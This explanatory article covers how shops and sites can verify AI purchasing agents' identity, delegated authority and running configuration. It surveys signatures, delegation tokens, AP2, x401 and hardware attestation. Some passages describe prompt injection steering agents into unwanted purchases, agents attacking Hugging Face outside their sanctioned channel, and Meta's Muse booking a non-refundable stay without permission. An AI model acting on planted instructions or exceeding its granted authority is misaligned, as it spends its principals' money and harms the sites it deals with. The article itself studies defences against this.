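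A workload identity comes from the platform that runs a program (the workload), not from the program's operator. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a specification for giving each workload an identity it can prove to other services. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has previewed identities of this kind for agents, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. AWS assigns each identity using information from the service that runs the workload, and the workload proves its identity to outside services with a signed token or a certificate.

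The preview helps a company tell its own agents apart. Companies often run several agents under one role (a named set of permissions), so AWS's access controls treat them alike. With separate identities, a company can give its purchasing and customer service agents different permissions and see in AWS's activity log which agent did what.

The main difference for the shop is whom it has to trust. With Web Bot Auth, the firm vouches for its own key, and the shop needs no prior relationship with anyone. AWS vouches for the agent when it has a workload identity, which is better evidence if the firm might be dishonest, but the shop must accept AWS as an issuer and know that the identity belongs to the firm. The identity also doesn't by itself establish which prompt or model the agent uses. To establish that, the platform would have to tie the key to a measurement of the software, as hardware attestation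 does.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at firm.example signed the covered parts of the order. Several questions remain.

**The user behind the request.** An agent service with a million customers may sign all their requests with the same key. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords through Ezra can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, proposed a remedy that includes a Hashed User ID. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes this ID as a way for sites to act against one account behind a shared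 agent. A shop could use an account identifier to tell that two orders came from the same customer, but it would need separate proof that the customer had agreed to either.

A valid signature doesn't show which configuration an agent is running. The firm's key still works after the firm rewrites its system prompt or the provider substitutes a cheaper model. Web Bot Auth is designed to let a site recognise the same party over time, even when that party replaces its keys. If Grok's messages had been signed, every signature would have remained valid throughout the Grok incidents.

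**Copies can share a key.** If the firm runs 50 copies of its agent with one key, the shop can't tell which copy placed the order, or whether all 50 have the same prompt. The key may not even identify the operator. Rijo reports that Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, signs browser traffic with the service's own key, and that keys for individual customers are only planned. If the firm used that browser, the signature would identify Amazon's platform rather than the firm. Meunier and Major advise operators to give separate agents separate keys and directories.

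If a firm's key is stolen, the firm can only remove it from the directory and wait for each shop to refresh its copy, because the protocol has no way to revoke a key. In the draft's example, the directory lets verifiers keep their copy for 24 hours, so the thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the firm removed it. Short signature lifetimes, which Meunier and Major describe as the only faster defence, limit the use of a stolen signature but don't stop a thief who has the key from making new ones.

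### Agents outside their sanctioned channel

The attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, shows how long attribution can take when an agent doesn't identify itself. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

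Web Bot Auth would probably not have shortened this delay. Signing is voluntary, and the scheme is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. An agent acting outside its sanctioned channel is usually no longer using the software that adds the signatures, or can send requests that bypass it. If the operator instead signs all traffic at a gateway, and the agent has no other way out, even unauthorised requests will carry the operator's signature, and the site could identify the operator from the first one it logs. If the agent finds a way around the gateway, its requests will be unsigned.

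Identities for individual workloads could also help the operator narrow its own search. After a site reports an attack, the operator can compare the time and target with each agent's logs. This works only if the operator suspects that one of its agents was involved and the agent's activity passed through a service that keeps logs.

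## Did the principal authorise this message?

The shop can use the firm's signature on the $480 order to identify whom to contact if something goes wrong. To know whether the studio will pay, the shop also needs evidence of delegation, meaning that the studio, as principal, gave the agent limited permission to act on its behalf.

Many people skip this step and lend the agent their login. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, who gives her household's AI assistant her frequent flyer password to watch fares. The assistant redeems 120,000 miles. The airline sees a valid login and can't tell whether Sarah, her husband or an intruder was behind the request. The login also let the assistant do anything Sarah could do, not just watch fares. A World Bank report covered in the same article recommends that every grant of authority record the principal, the person who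 made the grant, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the validity period, the current status, and whether the agent may delegate further.

### Identity, agent and delegation tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes making such a grant checkable with standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service access to data held by another, so that a calendar, for example, can read flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login, in which an identity service such as Google confirms who the user is with a signed token.

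For the purchasing agent, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Someone at the studio logs in to the identity service, which issues an ID token describing that person.
2. The same person registers the firm's agent with the service. The agent gets its own Agent-ID token, which holds a unique identifier and, optionally, a description of the system and its limitations.
3. The person signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their digests, along with the scope (what the agent may do) and an expiry time or an address for checking whether the grant still stands.
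4. The agent presents the tokens to the shop, which checks the signatures, recomputes the digests and compares the order with the scope.

The digests stop a thief from pairing the studio's delegation token with another agent's identity. Like the signature on an agent card, they don't show which configuration is running.

South and colleagues acknowledge that the design has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately for each service the agent deals with, and the identity service can track which services the agent uses. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can present without going back to a central service, give more privacy, but the tools for renewing and revoking them are less mature.

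### Turning an instruction into a limit

The studio told the firm that the agent "may spend up to $500". The firm's guardrail applies that limit to each order, but the studio's owner may have meant $500 in total.

South and colleagues consider natural language too imprecise to enforce by itself. They suggest that a language model translate the instruction into structured rules, that the user review the rules, and that ordinary software enforce them. They prefer rules about resources, such as which accounts or folders an agent can use, to rules about tasks. Software can easily check whether an agent opened a forbidden folder, but not whether it followed an instruction to "buy sensible supplies". The user can still miss a mistranslation, and South and colleagues leave to future work how reliably models translate.

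Even a correct rule can get lost on its way into a token. In an example from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a token that merely permits sending mail. The mail service validates the token and would just as readily deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the condition for avoiding this as a relation between sets:

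```
effects the controls allow  ⊆  effects the approved policy allows
```

If the studio's grant is converted into a token for "placing orders" that omits the spending limit, the token allows an $800 order that the grant does not. Checking the token's signature won't reveal the problem, because the limit was not part of what was signed.

### Narrowing and revoking a grant

Suppose the purchasing agent gives part of the job to a second agent that specialises in paper. The studio's grant covers art supplies, up to $500, until 30 June. The purchasing agent passes on a narrower grant, for paper only, up to $200, until 5 June. The shop should apply every restriction in the chain, so that each link can reduce the authority but never increase it. If the second grant had allowed $800, the paper agent could still spend no more than $500.

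Cryptography can enforce this. In a macaroon, a kind of token that Zhou and Zhang mention, the issuer computes a new signature for each restriction by hashing it with the previous signature as the key. Any holder can add a restriction in the same way, but removing one would require reversing the hash function. The signatures protect whatever limits people choose, but some systems let a language model pick the initial scope, and a token whose scope is too wide is still valid.

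Agents in different organisations may also describe the same resource differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent translate the limits into its own terms and send the translation back for approval before it starts. An accounting agent, for instance, might reply that it interprets the request as read-only access to two columns of a transactions dataset.

To revoke a grant, the studio marks it as withdrawn at the address given in the token. This stops the agent from acting for the studio without affecting the firm's other customers, whereas removing the firm's signing key would affect them all. The shop learns of the withdrawal only when it checks. It can check at every order, or save time by keeping a signed copy of the status, but then it may miss a recent withdrawal. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by executives of the identity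 company ChainIT, sets the maximum age of that copy at the smaller of two limits, one for the transaction's risk and one from the organisation's policy. If these are ten minutes and five minutes, the shop can rely on a status signed at 12:00 until 12:05. If the studio withdraws the grant at 12:01, the shop may still accept the agent's orders for another four minutes. For high-risk payments, the paper requires a live check.

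Delegation chains complicate revocation further. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent path of authority remains. So if the studio and a second customer both authorised the paper agent, the second customer's grant would remain after the studio withdrew its own. Revocation cannot undo what an agent has already done. Cancelling an order that the shop has received requires the shop's cooperation, and an agent cannot take back information it has disclosed.

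### Binding approval to one transaction

A grant with a scope covers many possible orders, whereas in transaction binding the principal signs the exact terms of one order. European payment rules already require something similar for certain payments, where the authentication code must be tied to the amount and the payee.

The toy hash function from the manifest example shows how this works. Suppose the shop is payee number 7, with digest 71, and the amount is $480, with digest 48. Combining them gives 3 × 71 + 5 × 48 + 2 = 455, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 97. The studio signs 67. If the amount changes to $490, the combined digest becomes 82, and the studio's signature no longer matches. Blackburn and colleagues would include many more fields, including the account paying, the currency, the fees, a nonce and an expiry time. They also fix the format of each field, because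 "480" and "480.00" would otherwise have different digests.

The studio's signed approval shows whether the studio authorised the amount in the order, because only the studio can sign a new approval. The firm's own signature on the order can't show this, because the firm's agent, or a thief with the firm's key, can change the amount and sign again.

Suppose the studio's mandate allows $500 in total, and the studio also approves the terms of each order. The table compares four orders, all validly signed by the firm. The first three concern the same $480 approval, and the fourth belongs to a separate mandate under which the agent has already spent $200 and $180.

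| Order | $500 or less? | Matches an approval? | Approval unused? | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480, as approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | $480 |
| Changed to $490 before payment | Yes | No | Yes | $490 |
| The $480 order again, after payment | Yes | Yes | No | $960 |
| $150, after $200 and $180 | Yes | Yes | Yes | $530 |

Only the first order should go through, yet all four pass a simple check against $500. Comparing digests catches the altered amount. The repeated order has the right digest, so the verifier must also record which approvals the agent has used. The last order fails only on the running total, which the shop can't calculate if the agent spent the first $380 elsewhere. Some party that handles every payment, such as the studio's bank, has to keep the balance.

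That party must check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible step. Otherwise two orders could both pass the check before the money for either is set aside. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of two $4,000 payments that arrive together when $5,000 remains in the month's budget. The system reserves money for one and rejects the other. Dividing the budget among helper agents doesn't solve the problem by itself, because two helpers with limits of $300 each can together overspend a $500 budget without either exceeding its own limit.

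Lost replies cause another problem. Suppose the agent submits the $480 order and the connection drops before the shop confirms it. A conventional program would repeat the request with the same identifier, and the shop would recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead revise its plan, as Zhou and Zhang point out, by splitting the order in two or trying another seller. The new requests have new identifiers, so nothing marks them as repeats. It is safest to keep the $480 reserved until somebody finds out what happened to the first request.

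A shop that sees the mandate also learns how much the studio is prepared to pay. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true, could show that the order complies with the studio's rules while keeping the spending limit private. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) built a proof of concept along these lines in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*. It implements only part of their model and does not yet tie the proof to the circumstances in which the agent acts.

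### AP2, x401 and the Authority Protocol

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an agent's authority comes from mandates, which are signed records of what the user has approved. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money. Each begins as an open mandate. According to Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, an open mandate holds the user's constraints, such as a budget and allowed payment methods. The mandate closes when the basket is final, and then covers one specific amount.

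Under the AP2 specification, the merchant first signs the contents of the basket. The agent then prepares the mandates and gets them signed through a "Trusted Surface". A cryptographic hash binds the closed Checkout Mandate to the basket the merchant signed, so the merchant can confirm that the approval covers those goods at that price.

A closed mandate doesn't always mean that a person saw the basket. The AP2 overview describes it as capturing the user's "(or agent's)" authorisation. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that version 0.2, which Google released on 28 April 2026, added purchases with no human present, such as buying event tickets the moment they go on sale. The shop should therefore check whether a closed mandate rests on the user's approval of that basket or on the agent's reading of an earlier budget.

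x401, from the identity company Proof, starts with a demand from the website. Buchner and Agarwal, in *x401*, specify how a site answers an agent's request with a list of the credentials it requires, for example proof of age or of membership in an organisation. The agent obtains the proof from software that holds the user's credentials, and then repeats its request with the proof attached. The site checks who issued the credential, whether it meets the stated conditions, whether it has expired or been revoked, and whether the nonce is fresh.

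The x401 specification makes evidence of delegation optional, although Help Net Security's launch account, *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*, describes the protocol as binding identity and authorisation together. Any such evidence has to come from an additional credential or a signed mandate such as AP2's. The first draft, Buchner and Louie's *x401*, required the agent to tie the proof to its own identifier, but version 0.2.0 leaves this to each site. If the proof isn't tied to the agent, the shop learns that somebody with the right credential took part, but not that this person authorised the agent placing the order.

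Blackburn and colleagues' Authority Protocol addresses a problem that individual shoppers don't have, which is that the person who signed for the studio may have changed jobs since. The protocol bases authority on a versioned record of who may act for the organisation, in what role and up to what amount, and an agent can receive only part of the authority its human sponsor holds. Once the system has evaluated a payment and reserved the money, it issues a single-use credential for that payment only. Ten conditions must then hold before the payment goes out, including current authority, fresh status, any required approvals, a matching digest and a valid, unused credential. The component that sends the payment recomputes the digest from the actual instruction before using the credential.

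| Protocol | Source of authority | Main checks before the act | Left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Mandates recording the user's approval | The mandate matches the basket the merchant signed | The user's real-world identity |
| x401 | A credential from an issuer the site accepts | Issuer, claims, expiry, revocation, nonce | Delegation and payment |
| Authority Protocol | The organisation's record of who may act | Current authority, approvals, balance, exact terms, single use | Whether an approver was deceived |

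Trevor Butterworth of Indicio raised the first gap in the table. According to Biometric Update, he argues that AP2 does not independently establish who the person behind an agent is. Indicio sells digital credentials, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is sound because a signature shows only that someone controls a key. A shop could combine AP2 with x401 to cover both identity and purchase, provided it also checked that the two proofs concerned the same person and agent.

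There is little measured evidence for any of these designs. Blackburn and colleagues report no measurements of the Authority Protocol, though they cite Lan and colleagues, who added single-use enforcement to AP2 to counter replay when several requests arrive at once. South and colleagues offer a design whose translation step is untested. The nearest speed figure is for a different delegation scheme, AIP. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández relay its developer's finding that verification added less than a millisecond in a real deployment with several agents. That makes the cryptography fast enough to run on every order, but the figure doesn't measure how often the principal would have refused a valid order.

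### A valid order that nobody wanted

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorisation establishes whether the sender had permission to make the request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that neither a proven identity nor a general delegation shows that a specific request complies with policy. Intent is whether the principal wanted this particular result, and a request can comply with every policy without being wanted.

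In the earlier example, a product page carried planted instructions to buy $480 of gift cards. That order fails if the studio's grant covers only art supplies and the shop's signed basket identifies the goods. An attacker who knows this will instead steer the agent towards $480 of badly overpriced paper. The paper order passes the checks on the firm's signature, the delegation token, the scope and the running total. It also passes the mandate check if the agent can close mandates by itself.

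A purchase that an agent makes by mistake looks the same to the shop as one the user authorised. Biometric Update, citing internal chats obtained by Reuters, reports that employees testing Meta's Muse agent complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Meta called the problems "isolated incidents".

The protocols can't close this gap on their own, because the error occurs before anyone signs anything. The AP2 specification has the agent work out what the user wants and then assemble the mandates, but explicitly leaves the details of the first step out of scope.

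Some defences act inside the agent. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its grant from information that can enlarge the grant. A product page may supply a price, but it has no authority to approve a new payee. CaMeL, one of the systems they survey, plans the task separately from reading untrusted data and tracks the source of each value before a tool call. This makes it harder for text on a page to add a step to the plan, although false information could still lead to a bad choice. The shop can't tell from a delegation token whether the firm uses such a defence, because the defence is part of the agent's configuration.

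Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider believes the agent had permission to perform. South and colleagues say it remains uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents, but they note that Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. They argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. In the overpriced paper case, however, a valid delegation would probably help the shop demand payment from the studio.

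### Asking the principal each time

Having the studio approve each order would narrow the gap considerably, as long as the approval screen is independent of the agent. A person who sees "gift cards, $480" will probably refuse, and transaction binding prevents the agent from substituting something else after approval. But a hijacked agent that writes its own summary could describe the gift cards as paper, so the screen should display the basket that the merchant signed and compute the digest from the same data.

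Approval still fails if the person misunderstands the purchase. For example, someone who doesn't know the price of paper may approve the overpriced order. Blackburn and colleagues list deception, coercion and collusion among the risks their protocol does not remove.

Approval also takes attention. At 30 seconds per order, approving ten orders a day takes five minutes, but approving a thousand takes more than eight hours, which defeats the studio's purpose in delegating its shopping. People stop reading the requests long before that point. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant requests without proper review. The signature on such an approval is still valid, so it doesn't show whether the user reviewed the order.

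Most designs therefore require human approval only for unusual transactions. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, a company lets its agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice without human approval, but a $50,000 payment to a new vendor requires two people to approve the same digest. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limits for later payments. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related steps into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold.

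An attacker who knows the threshold can place orders that will escape attention. An agent under hostile control could make five unnecessary payments of $5,000 to an approved vendor before any person had to look. The monthly total matters more than the limit per payment, because it caps what the company can lose without anyone's approval. For the studio, a $500 limit on the total caps the loss at $500 even when every check on intent fails. The firm's guardrail limits only each order to $500, so repeated orders can exceed that amount.

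### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE among the candidates. The paper asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey the intent behind that action, and how to tie its identity to that of the human who approves its work. It also asks how to grant an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. It does not prescribe a design.

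Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract for a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorisation for agents.

The intended result is a practice guide with example implementations built from commercially available technology. Booth and colleagues proposed that the first phase would cover agents inside an enterprise that controls both the agents and the systems they use. They left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. From the shop's perspective, the firm's purchasing agent is an external agent of this kind.

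## Can hardware show what code and prompt are running?

The shop can now check the firm's signature and the studio's mandate, but both checks would still pass if the firm had changed the agent's system prompt. To learn what the agent was running, the shop needs evidence from the machine it ran on. In remote attestation, hardware in the machine records each piece of software as it loads and signs the record with a key that the machine's owner can't read.

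Most designs combine this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. Cloud companies rent out TEEs under the name "confidential computing".

### Attester, verifier and relying party

*RFC 9334*, an IETF document on remote attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party acts on that result. In the purchasing example, the firm's server is the attester and the shop is the relying party. The shop could also be its own verifier, but then it would have to handle evidence formats from several chip makers, so it may prefer to use a specialist.

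The verifier needs an endorsement and a reference value. An endorsement is a manufacturer's statement, such as a certificate, that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Without it, the firm could sign with a key it had generated itself. A reference value is the measurement that the approved software should produce, and without one the verifier could not tell which software had produced a genuine measurement.

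In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the firm's server sends its evidence to the verifier in advance and shows the result to any number of shops. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the shop, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model avoids a delay on each order, but the result may be out of date by the time the shop reads it.

### From launch to a signed report

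A measurement is a digest of the software that a machine loads. Machines load software in layers, and each layer measures the next before starting it. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, startup code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. No layer may alter its own measurement, because a modified bootloader could then report the digest of the original.

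In one common design, the hardware combines these digests in a register. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. Using the toy hash function from the manifest example, suppose the register starts at 0, and the server loads an agent program with digest 10 and then the system prompt, whose digest is 63. After the program loads, the register holds 3 × 0 + 5 × 10 + 2 = 52. After the prompt loads, the sum is 3 × 52 + 5 × 63 + 2 = 473, so the register holds 85, the remainder when 473 is divided by 97. With the edited prompt, whose digest is 73, the register would hold 38.

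Attesting to one order then takes four steps:

1. The shop sends a fresh nonce.
2. The agent program writes its order and requests a report. The hardware signs the register's value together with the nonce and a digest of the order.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the nonce against the one the shop sent, and the register's value against the reference value, 85.
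4. The shop hashes the order it received and compares the result with the digest in the report.

The fourth step guards against attaching one agent's report to another agent's order. Suppose the firm runs the published agent on one server but has a different agent write the orders on another. The firm could forward the shop's nonce to the first server and attach the resulting report to the second agent's order. The digests would not match, as long as the published program requests reports only on orders it wrote itself. The shop or its verifier has to confirm this by reading the program's code.

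Alternatively, the program can generate a signing key inside the TEE and include the public key's digest in the report. The shop checks the report once and then accepts orders signed with that key, because only the measured program can use it. A Web Bot Auth signature made with this key would identify the software as well as the operator.

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested the version that puts a digest of the agent's output in the report. The verifier accepted a report with the expected measurements and a fresh nonce. It rejected a report with an altered model digest, an old report presented under a new nonce, and a valid report attached to a forged outcome. The experiment used a software emulator and a stand-in for the model digest, so it tested the protocol but not a chip's resistance to tampering.

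Sokolov also points out that a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an auditor can't expect to rerun the same prompt and get the same answer. The hardware's report ties one answer to one state of the machine, but it doesn't show that the same machine would give that answer again.

### Where the reference value comes from

If the firm publishes its agent program, anyone can compute the measurement it should produce. The firm can make the measurement cover the system prompt too by including the prompt in the software image that the server loads at launch. To keep the prompt private, the firm can publish only the resulting measurement, as a commitment that an auditor can check.

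Apple has deployed this kind of check in Private Cloud Compute, which answers requests too demanding for the models on a user's iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, in which the company puts the measurements of all code that runs on its servers in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can rewrite undetected. Before sending a request, the user's device, acting as both verifier and relying party, checks that a server's attested measurement matches a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it. Apple could still release a harmful build, but it would have to log the build first.

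Outside researchers can examine what Apple has logged. The company promised to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant update comes out first. A build can therefore be in use for weeks before anyone outside Apple has inspected it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading a release and running it on a Mac. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers must work out how the rest behaves from its compiled form.

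Apple's system would not by itself settle a dispute about a system prompt. The user's device sends the prompt with each request, along with the choice of model and its settings, so the log of server software doesn't cover it. Apple's main goal was to keep users' data private, which depends more on what the server can do with a prompt than on what the prompt contains.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that the new servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that some protections were not ready at the announcement and that Apple planned to add them during beta testing.

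### Proof-of-Guardrail

Apple publishes its whole software image, but many operators regard their prompts as trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves only that a public guardrail ran and keeps the rest of the agent private.

The measured part is an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. After the hardware has measured the wrapper, the operator loads its private agent, including the system prompt. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. For each answer, the hardware signs a report with the wrapper's measurement, m, and a commitment to the user's input, x, and the response, r:

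```
d = Hash(x, r)
```

The user recomputes m from the public code and d from the conversation, and checks the signature against the TEE platform's published certificate.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in AWS's Nitro Enclaves. The agent could reach a language model only through a local server inside the enclave, which applied the guardrail. In simulated attacks, the checks caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed report and all 100 changes to the response.

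In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the agent could request reports as one of its tools. This version hashed the response but not the input, so an operator could take a genuine reply to one question, such as "Yes, that is safe", and present it with its valid report as the reply to another. Hashing the input too prevents this, and adding a nonce from the user would also stop the operator from reusing an old reply when somebody repeats a question.

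The researchers timed two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | In the TEE | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing the answer (same test) | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing the answer (same test) | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |
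| Creating the report | 0.098 s | | |
| Checking the report | 0.005 s | | |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, the mean of the two Llama Guard figures. The average across all four rows with a comparison is about 30%. These percentages are rough because times varied widely between runs. Jin and colleagues attribute the overhead to encryption and to the proxies that carry network traffic in and out of the enclave. A tenth of a second for each report is negligible for a purchasing agent.

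The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. Over a month of continuous use, that is about $140 instead of $8. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold all its software in memory. The firm could easily afford the difference for one agent, but a hobbyist running a free chatbot might not bother.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a valid proof as proof of safety, and they give several reasons:

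- Guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of those it flagged were in fact safe.
- A dishonest operator can study the guardrail, because its code is public, and find wording that gets past it. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice along with a valid proof.
- The wrapper may have a flaw that lets the private agent bypass the guardrail, for example by running its own commands inside the enclave. They suggest restricting whatever the operator loads later to prompts and other files that can't execute.
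- The proof doesn't establish that outside services are trustworthy. Users must decide that for themselves.

They recommend that users demand proof of a guardrail that the wider community has tested and considers good practice, since few people will evaluate one themselves. For the purchasing agent, a simple rule such as "block orders above $500" is a better choice than a classifier, because software can apply the rule exactly and persuasive wording doesn't affect the comparison. The wrapper still needs to read the amount from the order itself rather than from the agent's description of it.

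### Omega

Omega, the system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), attests to much more of the agent. It runs the agents and the language model inside one confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. The model's calculations run on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, which has its own protected memory and attestation.

A confidential machine takes about 18 seconds to start, so Omega's agents share one instead of each having its own. Hardware privilege levels separate them, so that an agent can't alter the software that measures and supervises it.

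Omega's reports cover the platform, model weights, agent code and policy, as well as any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. They also cover the user's input and the result. Measuring all of this for every request would take too long, so Omega uses differential attestation, which measures each part again only when it may have changed:

1. At startup, the hardware measures a small monitor program. The monitor and the layers above it then measure the rest of the platform, and startup continues only if each measurement matches its reference value. The platform also checks the graphics chip's own attestation.
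2. On first contact, the user sends a nonce. The hardware's report includes the nonce, a digest of the graphics chip's report and a digest of a new public key. After checking the report, the user and the platform agree on an encryption key for all later requests.
3. When an agent first runs, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy, and stores the digests in protected memory.
4. For each request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored digests and the user's nonce in a new report.

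In Bodea and colleagues' tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output. Repeating all of this for each of 100 requests would take about 43 minutes. Attesting the platform, model and agent only once would reduce the total to about 46 seconds.

On a set of web tasks, Omega took 7% longer per step than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than agents in containers, a lighter form of isolation. It was 5–20% faster than separate confidential machines. These comparisons exclude Omega's measuring time. The prototype also lacked the hardware privilege levels and ran without the measured startup in these tests. The researchers estimate from a separate test that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03%.

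Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to check the attestation protocol. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega platform computed the result. The proof covers a mathematical model of the protocol and assumes the hardware's attestation works, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the prototype.

Because the report covers the policy, a user can confirm which rules applied to the agent. In one test, a planted instruction told a shopping agent that guitars must be bought in pairs. This kind of attack succeeded in 90% of trials without a policy and in none with a policy that allowed only one purchase. The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so the result shows that Omega enforces its rules but not whether users would think of the right ones.

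The two systems cover different parts of the purchasing agent's manifest:

| Part | Proof-of-Guardrail | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Not covered, since an outside service runs the model | Digest of the weights |
| Precision | Not covered | Fixed by the weight file |
| Serving software | Not covered | Measured |
| System prompt | Private and loaded later | Measured with the agent |
| Tool list | Public code lists the outside services | Measured with the agent |
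| Guardrail | Measured | Measured, as a policy |
| Memory | Not covered | Encrypted storage that detects changes and old copies |

### A prompt that arrives after launch

In the toy example, the register held 52 before the prompt loaded. If the agent program fetched the prompt from a database after launch, and nothing added the prompt's digest to the register, the value would stay at 52 and the shop would see a valid report whatever the prompt contained. The same applies to routing rules, spending limits and any other settings that a program downloads while it runs.

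The firm can close this gap by having the measured program hash each prompt as it arrives and include the hash in the report. The shop or its verifier must be able to inspect the program's code to confirm that it hashes the same text it sends to the model.

If the prompt is a template with gaps, the program can report separate digests for the fixed text and the inserted data. The shop compares the fixed text's digest with the published value, and an auditor can check the inserted data's digest later.

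### Tools and models on other machines

The purchasing agent searches for products through another company's service. The firm's report can show that the agent program calls this service. Jin and colleagues suggest having the program accept only the service's known certificate, which proves that the genuine service answered. Neither measure shows which code the service was running or whether its prices were right. That would require the other company to attest to its own server. Omega's design lists attestation as a defence against malicious tools but also treats outside services as untrusted.

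A model behind an outside API raises the same problem. The firm could attest only to the parts on its own server, so the provider could switch to a cheaper model without changing the firm's measurement.

Jin and colleagues' experiment had this weakness. Their agent used GPT-5.1 through an API, and they called the Llama Guard 3 model through OpenRouter. Their report could prove that the wrapper requested a safety verdict from OpenRouter, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced it. Running the guardrail model inside a TEE would fix this but would require more expensive hardware.

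The main model's provider would also have to attest, but it could keep its weights private because the report only has to include their digest. If a separate company developed the model, that company could publish the reference digest. It could also encrypt the weights and withhold the key until the provider's server passed attestation, as Birkholz and colleagues describe. The attestation would have to cover the provider's serving software too, since steering vectors like those Anthropic listed for Claude Fable 5 change a model's behaviour without changing the weight files. Cryptographic proofs of inference would not require special hardware.

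### Changes after launch

Measurement at launch records what the machine loaded but not what has happened since. If an attacker exploits a bug and takes control of the running program, the register keeps its old value. A nonce doesn't help, because it shows only that the report is new. A server that started in January can sign a fresh report in June containing the January measurement.

Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured once it has passed the check, and they don't defend against a later compromise. Apple tries to prevent later compromises. Its original servers refuse to load new code while running and have no remote login for administrators. Apple wrote the layers that handle requests in a programming language that rules out many memory errors, and the servers regularly recycle the memory that has held users' data.

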